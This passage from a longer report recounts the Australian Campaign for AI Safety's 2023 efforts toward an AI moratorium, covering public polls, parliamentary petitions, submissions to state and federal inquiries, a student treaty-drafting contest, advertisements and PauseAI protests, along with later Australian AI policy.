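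Opponents were a minority in all four pause polls. But when Public First asked about "banning new research into AI" that March, 24% thought it was a good idea and 48% thought it was a bad one. The campaign demands an indefinite end to general capabilities research, which goes further than a six-month pause but not as far as a ban on all research, so the pause polls probably overstate support for that demand.

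In October 2023 the campaign publicised a British poll by YouGov for Control AI, another advocacy group. It reported that 74% thought it crucial to prevent AI "from exceeding human capabilities" and that 60% endorsed a global ban on AI smarter than humans. PauseAI summarises the 74% differently, as support for the government preventing superhuman AI from "quickly" being created. PauseAI also quotes an American poll question about stopping AI from "quickly reaching superhuman capabilities", so the British question may well have included "quickly" too. If it did, respondents could have agreed with it because they wanted superhuman AI delayed, without wanting it prevented permanently.

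The closest Australian equivalent came more than two years later. *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) describes a University of Queensland survey of 933 people, 80% of whom would support delaying advanced AI by ten years if that cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%. Even a fifty-year delay had majority support. However, respondents were told to assume the most disputed part of Samoylov's case, that the danger is substantial and that waiting would remove nine-tenths of it. A person who doubts either claim could support the delay on those terms and still vote against a moratorium.

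## Petitions, submissions, a draft treaty, advertisements and protests

During the same months as its polling, the campaign petitioned the federal parliament, wrote to at least five governments and legislatures, and offered students prizes for drafting a treaty. It also bought advertisements and publicised other people's protests.

### Two petitions

Samoylov started electronic petition EN5163 to Australia's House of Representatives. Parliamentary staff were still reviewing it around the start of June 2023, and it opened for signatures later that month. Khoo and Samoylov counted 53 signatures by 29 June. Samoylov told subscribers that it closed on 12 July with 69.

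The House sets no minimum number of signatures, so 69 were enough. According to the Campaign for AI Safety, the petition reached the House on 31 July and went to Ed Husic, the Minister for Industry and Science, who had 90 days to answer. That gave him until 29 October. The campaign's last newsletter came out at about that time and doesn't mention a reply.

A reply would probably have changed little, judging by a later petition. Australian petitioners can get a written answer from a minister with very few signatures. In September 2025, PauseAI Australia collected 168 signatures for EN7777, which called for compulsory independent safety evaluations of frontier AI and for Australia to advocate a treaty pausing frontier AI development. The minister replied in December and, by PauseAI's account, declined to commit to either and pointed to voluntary measures.

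The threshold is much higher in Britain, where the government responds only to petitions with 10,000 signatures. Greg Colbourn submitted one there in June 2023, and the campaign promoted it repeatedly in its newsletters. *Seek a global moratorium on development of AI technology* (Colbourn, 2023) asked the government to seek a worldwide halt "until AI Safety/Alignment research catches up". The count rose from 36 in July to 48 in September. The campaign reported 48 again in late October, though it may not have updated the figure. The UK Parliament's final count, after six months, was 145. Two-thirds of those people signed after the September count, in a period that included the Bletchley summit, but it is unclear what prompted them.

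Both totals are small compared with the poll results. One in five of Roy Morgan's respondents said that AI presents a risk of extinction, equivalent to more than four million Australians. But few of those people are likely to have heard of EN5163, so its 69 signatures mostly show how small the campaign's reach was.

The Future of Life Institute drew far more signatures in October 2025 with a statement calling for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". The Center for AI Safety, the organisation behind the 2023 statement on extinction, reported more than 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates. That is over 700 times Samoylov's total. The comparison is a little unfair to him, because the institute was already well known and accepted signatures worldwide, while only Australian citizens and residents could sign EN5163.

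The institute would lift its prohibition once there was broad scientific consensus that superintelligence could be built safely, along with strong public support. Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, and others objected that a moratorium would be difficult to implement and that the statement gave no details of how to do it. The blogger Scott Alexander and others replied that a statement of consensus gives people a reason to work out the details. Samoylov's campaign had tried to supply some details two years earlier, in its submissions and its treaty competition.

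### What it asked governments for

A submission is a written response to a government or parliamentary consultation. Anyone can usually send one, which suits a group with little money, but officials don't have to follow it. In June 2023 the campaign responded to Britain's competition regulator and then, on 20 June, to the British government's policy paper on regulating AI. It had responded to the Australian government by early August and to the South Australian parliament by about the end of that month. In September it commented on a Canadian code of practice for generative AI, and it planned a submission to a United Nations review of AI governance.

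The Campaign for AI Safety wrote to the parliament of New South Wales, Australia's most populous state, more than once. Its July submission, *Inquiry into artificial intelligence (AI) in New South Wales* (2023), was entirely about copyright. The campaign wanted AI companies to get specific consent from the owner of every work they trained on, through a separate agreement rather than a checkbox in a website's terms. Companies would also have to publish a full list of their training data. "Fair use" exceptions would not cover training, and nobody could own copyright in material generated wholly or substantially by an AI model.

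The campaign gave three reasons for connecting copyright with the risk of human extinction. First, researchers argue over whether large models develop unexpected abilities or only repeat things from their training data, and a published list of that data would help settle the question. Second, paying artists, which 66% of American adults supported in the campaign's own tracker, would leave AI companies with less money and power. Third, if companies had to seek consent, they would need time to regroup, which might "cool down" the race between them.

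The third reason is the closest to a moratorium, and the weakest. Copyright law might delay a company that relies on scraped books and pictures, but once the company has paid for licences, it can train a model of any size. The expense could even help the richest companies by keeping smaller rivals out, which would work against the second reason. The argument for publishing training data is stronger because it doesn't depend on slowing anyone down.

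The campaign set out its broader demands in *Inquiry into Artificial Intelligence (AI) in NSW* (2023), a submission the NSW parliament received on 19 October. It began by acknowledging that AI "has improved people's lives overall". Its chapter on risks described privacy breaches, biased decisions, hacking, manipulation and bioterrorism, but not extinction. Several proposals could have come from an ordinary consumer group. One would let job applicants who were discriminated against by recruiting software sue the employer, the software company and the AI lab that trained the underlying model. The campaign also wanted the government to redirect its funding for the AI industry to safety research.

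The final recommendation, much more radical than the others, was that New South Wales prohibit anyone from developing general-purpose AI more powerful than GPT-4. To catch offenders, the state would monitor the electricity use of data centres and make cloud companies identify their customers and report heavy computing use. Penalties could include fines based on a company's worldwide turnover and criminal charges against its directors and employees.

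The campaign conceded that the ban would have minimal impact, because hardly anyone was developing such systems in New South Wales. Adopting it would therefore disrupt little, but it would also hardly reduce the danger unless other governments copied it. The campaign's proposals on supply might have mattered more, because Google, Meta and Microsoft all had customers in the state. The campaign wanted developers to disclose their training data and safety test results before selling high-risk systems there. Under its proposals, if Britain or the United States began licensing developers, only licensed developers could supply such systems to New South Wales.

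There was a mistake in the proposed rules for the state's own use of AI. The campaign wanted to bar government bodies from using any model trained with more than 10²³ FLOP, meaning arithmetic operations. It described this as roughly the computing behind GPT-3 and said that OpenAI's most-used services fell below it. That was almost certainly wrong. A common estimate of training compute is six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, and OpenAI trained it on about 300 billion tokens:

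6 × (175 × 10⁹) × (300 × 10⁹) ≈ 3.2 × 10²³

GPT-3 was about three times over the limit. ChatGPT ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, as the campaign had noted in July, and these very probably took even more computing. Read literally, the rule would have banned ChatGPT from government offices, yet the campaign attached guidelines for public servants who used it. A committee member could reasonably have wondered whether the campaign wanted to ban ChatGPT in government or guide its use.

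The federal submission was broadly similar. The campaign asked the government to update existing laws, create new bodies to handle AI-specific risks, and prohibit highly advanced AI that people could not interpret, acted without human oversight and showed signs of dangerous capabilities. Shine Lawyers, an Australian firm, added a submission on how people harmed by AI could seek redress. The campaign sent another on copyright after Google used the consultation to argue against copyright restrictions on AI training.

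South Australia's inquiry had a rather different purpose. The terms of reference in the Parliament of South Australia's *Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) covered crime, privacy and bias, but also how the state could gain "a competitive advantage in AI", partly by attracting investment. A group that wanted to stop AI from advancing was unlikely to get its main demand from such an inquiry. On 30 November, Michael Brown, who had proposed the committee in July, asked Parliament to note its report.

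### Australian policy since 2023

Australia's federal government chose a much milder course than the campaign had wanted. In January 2024 it published its *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia Consultation, Interim Response*. It was still considering mandatory guardrails. In the meantime, it planned to work with industry on a voluntary safety standard and voluntary labels for AI-generated material, and to appoint an expert advisory body.

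Australia also promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to create an AI safety institute. It had still not done so by March 2025, when a coalition of experts began the campaign described in *Australians for AI Safety launches new election campaign*, asking the next government to set up the institute and pass an AI Act with mandatory guardrails for high-risk uses. The government announced the institute late that year. PauseAI Australia counts the institute as one of its three main policy goals, and the other two, a treaty and guardrails, have not yet been achieved. The Seoul promise is enough to explain the government's decision, and there is no sign that Samoylov's submissions contributed to it.

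Human extinction has since become a subject that an Australian minister can discuss in public. Michael West Media's *Fears rogue AI could lead to ultimate demise of humans* (2026) previewed a lecture in which Andrew Leigh, the Assistant Productivity Minister, named rogue AI and an engineered pandemic as the most likely ways for humanity to end in the next hundred years. Leigh's concern did not come from Samoylov's campaign, as he had published a book on existential risk in 2021.

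### The treaty competition

The treaty competition was open to students of law, philosophy and related subjects worldwide. They had from late April to 15 July 2023 to write a treaty of no more than ten pages in English. The Campaign for AI Safety (2023) offered AUD 4,000 to the winner, AUD 1,000 to the runner-up and AUD 500 for third place, if the drafts met a basic standard. Entrants had to let the campaign publish their work and waive their copyright. This condition was odd because the campaign would soon demand stronger copyright for others, but a draft treaty is more useful if anyone can copy it.

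The judges were to score each draft on clarity, legality, effectiveness and comprehensiveness. The campaign used "legality" to mean that the treaty should be legally binding. A treaty binds only the states that agree to it, so the judges could only reward binding language. The campaign recruited the panel after announcing the contest, inviting professors of public law to apply. Its paid notice in Above the Law, a legal news site, described the judges as a mix of academics and practising lawyers. The notice listed "Survival of our species" as the first reason to take part. It also mentioned certificates that students could add to their CVs.

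The campaign received 43 entries, slightly more than it had expected, so judging took longer. The prizes came to about AUD 128 per entry. Khoo and Samoylov announced the results around the end of August. Neil Arven F. Tiozon, Jayson B. Corregidor and Anna Czarina C. Lee won as a team, Ketan Aggarwal came second and Kanishk Kumar Singh came third.

The campaign had limited what it could learn from the drafts, though, because the brief already fixed the main provisions, including a ban on training models with more than 500 million parameters. Entrants had to include that limit even if they thought it foolish. In October the campaign asked New South Wales for a far looser limit, at the level of GPT-4. OpenAI has not disclosed that model's size, but even GPT-3 had 350 times as many parameters as the treaty would have allowed.

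This left enforcement as the hardest problem for the students. If one country secretly keeps training larger models, the others need a way to detect this and a response severe enough to deter it. Ten pages leave little room to set that out. The Chemical Weapons Convention runs to well over a hundred pages with its annexes, largely because it spells out what inspectors can visit and how.

Researchers at Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute have since attempted the same task at much greater length. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) includes a draft treaty in an appendix. It discusses what governments should do even if the chance of extinction were "only" 10%, and proposes postponing superintelligence until adequate safeguards exist, which it suggests could take decades.

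### Advertisements

In spring 2023 the campaign tried out a radio advertisement on Star 102.7 FM and 4CA in Cairns, a small city in Queensland. Samoylov asked newsletter readers for their opinion of it. A small, isolated city is a good place to test an advertisement because researchers can survey residents before and after it airs and compare them with people in a similar place who didn't hear it. The campaign doesn't appear to have published such a comparison.

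Around the start of June, the campaign put up new billboards in San Francisco, where OpenAI has its headquarters, and Samoylov asked for donations to reach other cities. In August it promised subscribers that targeted billboards and audio advertisements would return. In late October it had a few billboards in London calling for a pause on "AI scaling", which means building more capable models with more computing power and data. The Bletchley summit was about to begin, so officials and journalists were paying more attention to AI than usual. The campaign acknowledged that Control AI was doing "bigger campaigning" in the same city.

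The campaign did not tell subscribers how much it spent on these advertisements or how many people saw them. In San Francisco and London, it may have cared less about the number of viewers than about reaching a few people at AI companies or the summit. That was sensible for a group with almost no money, but it makes the advertisements' effect even harder to measure.

### Protests and PauseAI

The campaign publicised many protests in 2023, but other people organised them, mostly under the PauseAI name.

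| Date in 2023 | Place | What protesters wanted | Organiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | Melbourne, where Sam Altman was speaking | Government action against OpenAI's pursuit of superintelligence | Michael Huang, with PauseAI |
| 29 June | Parliament Square, London | A pause from Rishi Sunak, then prime minister | PauseAI |
| 13 and 18 July | Outside the Foreign Office, London | A UN Security Council pause on the largest training runs | PauseAI |
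| 11 August | The Hague | Priority for AI risk from the Dutch government | PauseAI |
| 29 September | Meta's office, San Francisco | An end to releasing model weights, which let anyone run a model | Holly Elmore |
| 21 October | San Francisco, London, Jerusalem and several other places | Action from leaders on AI risk | PauseAI |
| 1 November | Bletchley Park | An immediate, indefinite pause on frontier AI | PauseAI |

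PauseAI's Australian timeline puts the Melbourne protest in February 2023, but that must be a mistake, since PauseAI did not yet exist.

The protest on 18 July coincided with the Security Council's first meeting on AI, which Britain had convened. Samoylov called the meeting "a great start" but wanted a moratorium on AGI as soon as possible. At Bletchley, PauseAI objected to the British government's caution about regulation. Matt Clifford, the prime minister's representative for the summit, had said that pausing AI development "would be premature" and that he didn't expect "hard controls" from the summit. PauseAI (2023) answered that no draft law would stop a company from building superintelligence. The Campaign for AI Safety had made a similar complaint to its subscribers in September.

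The campaign and PauseAI helped each other. The campaign sent Australian supporters to PauseAI's Discord server and the AGI Moratorium HQ Slack workspace, and PauseAI linked to British and Australian petitions. But nothing suggests a formal tie, such as shared staff or money. PauseAI's *Take action* advised people who disliked PauseAI but still wanted to fund AI safety to consider the Campaign for AI Safety, the Future of Life Institute and two other groups. This suggests that the campaign was not a branch of PauseAI.

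PauseAI is still active in 2026, though its Australian group is small and celebrated reaching 70 newsletter subscribers in January. In February, the group joined campaigners from 14 other countries in urging delegates at an AI summit in India to prioritize safety. PauseAI reports that the effort produced 2,000 signatures and 2,000 emails to policymakers.
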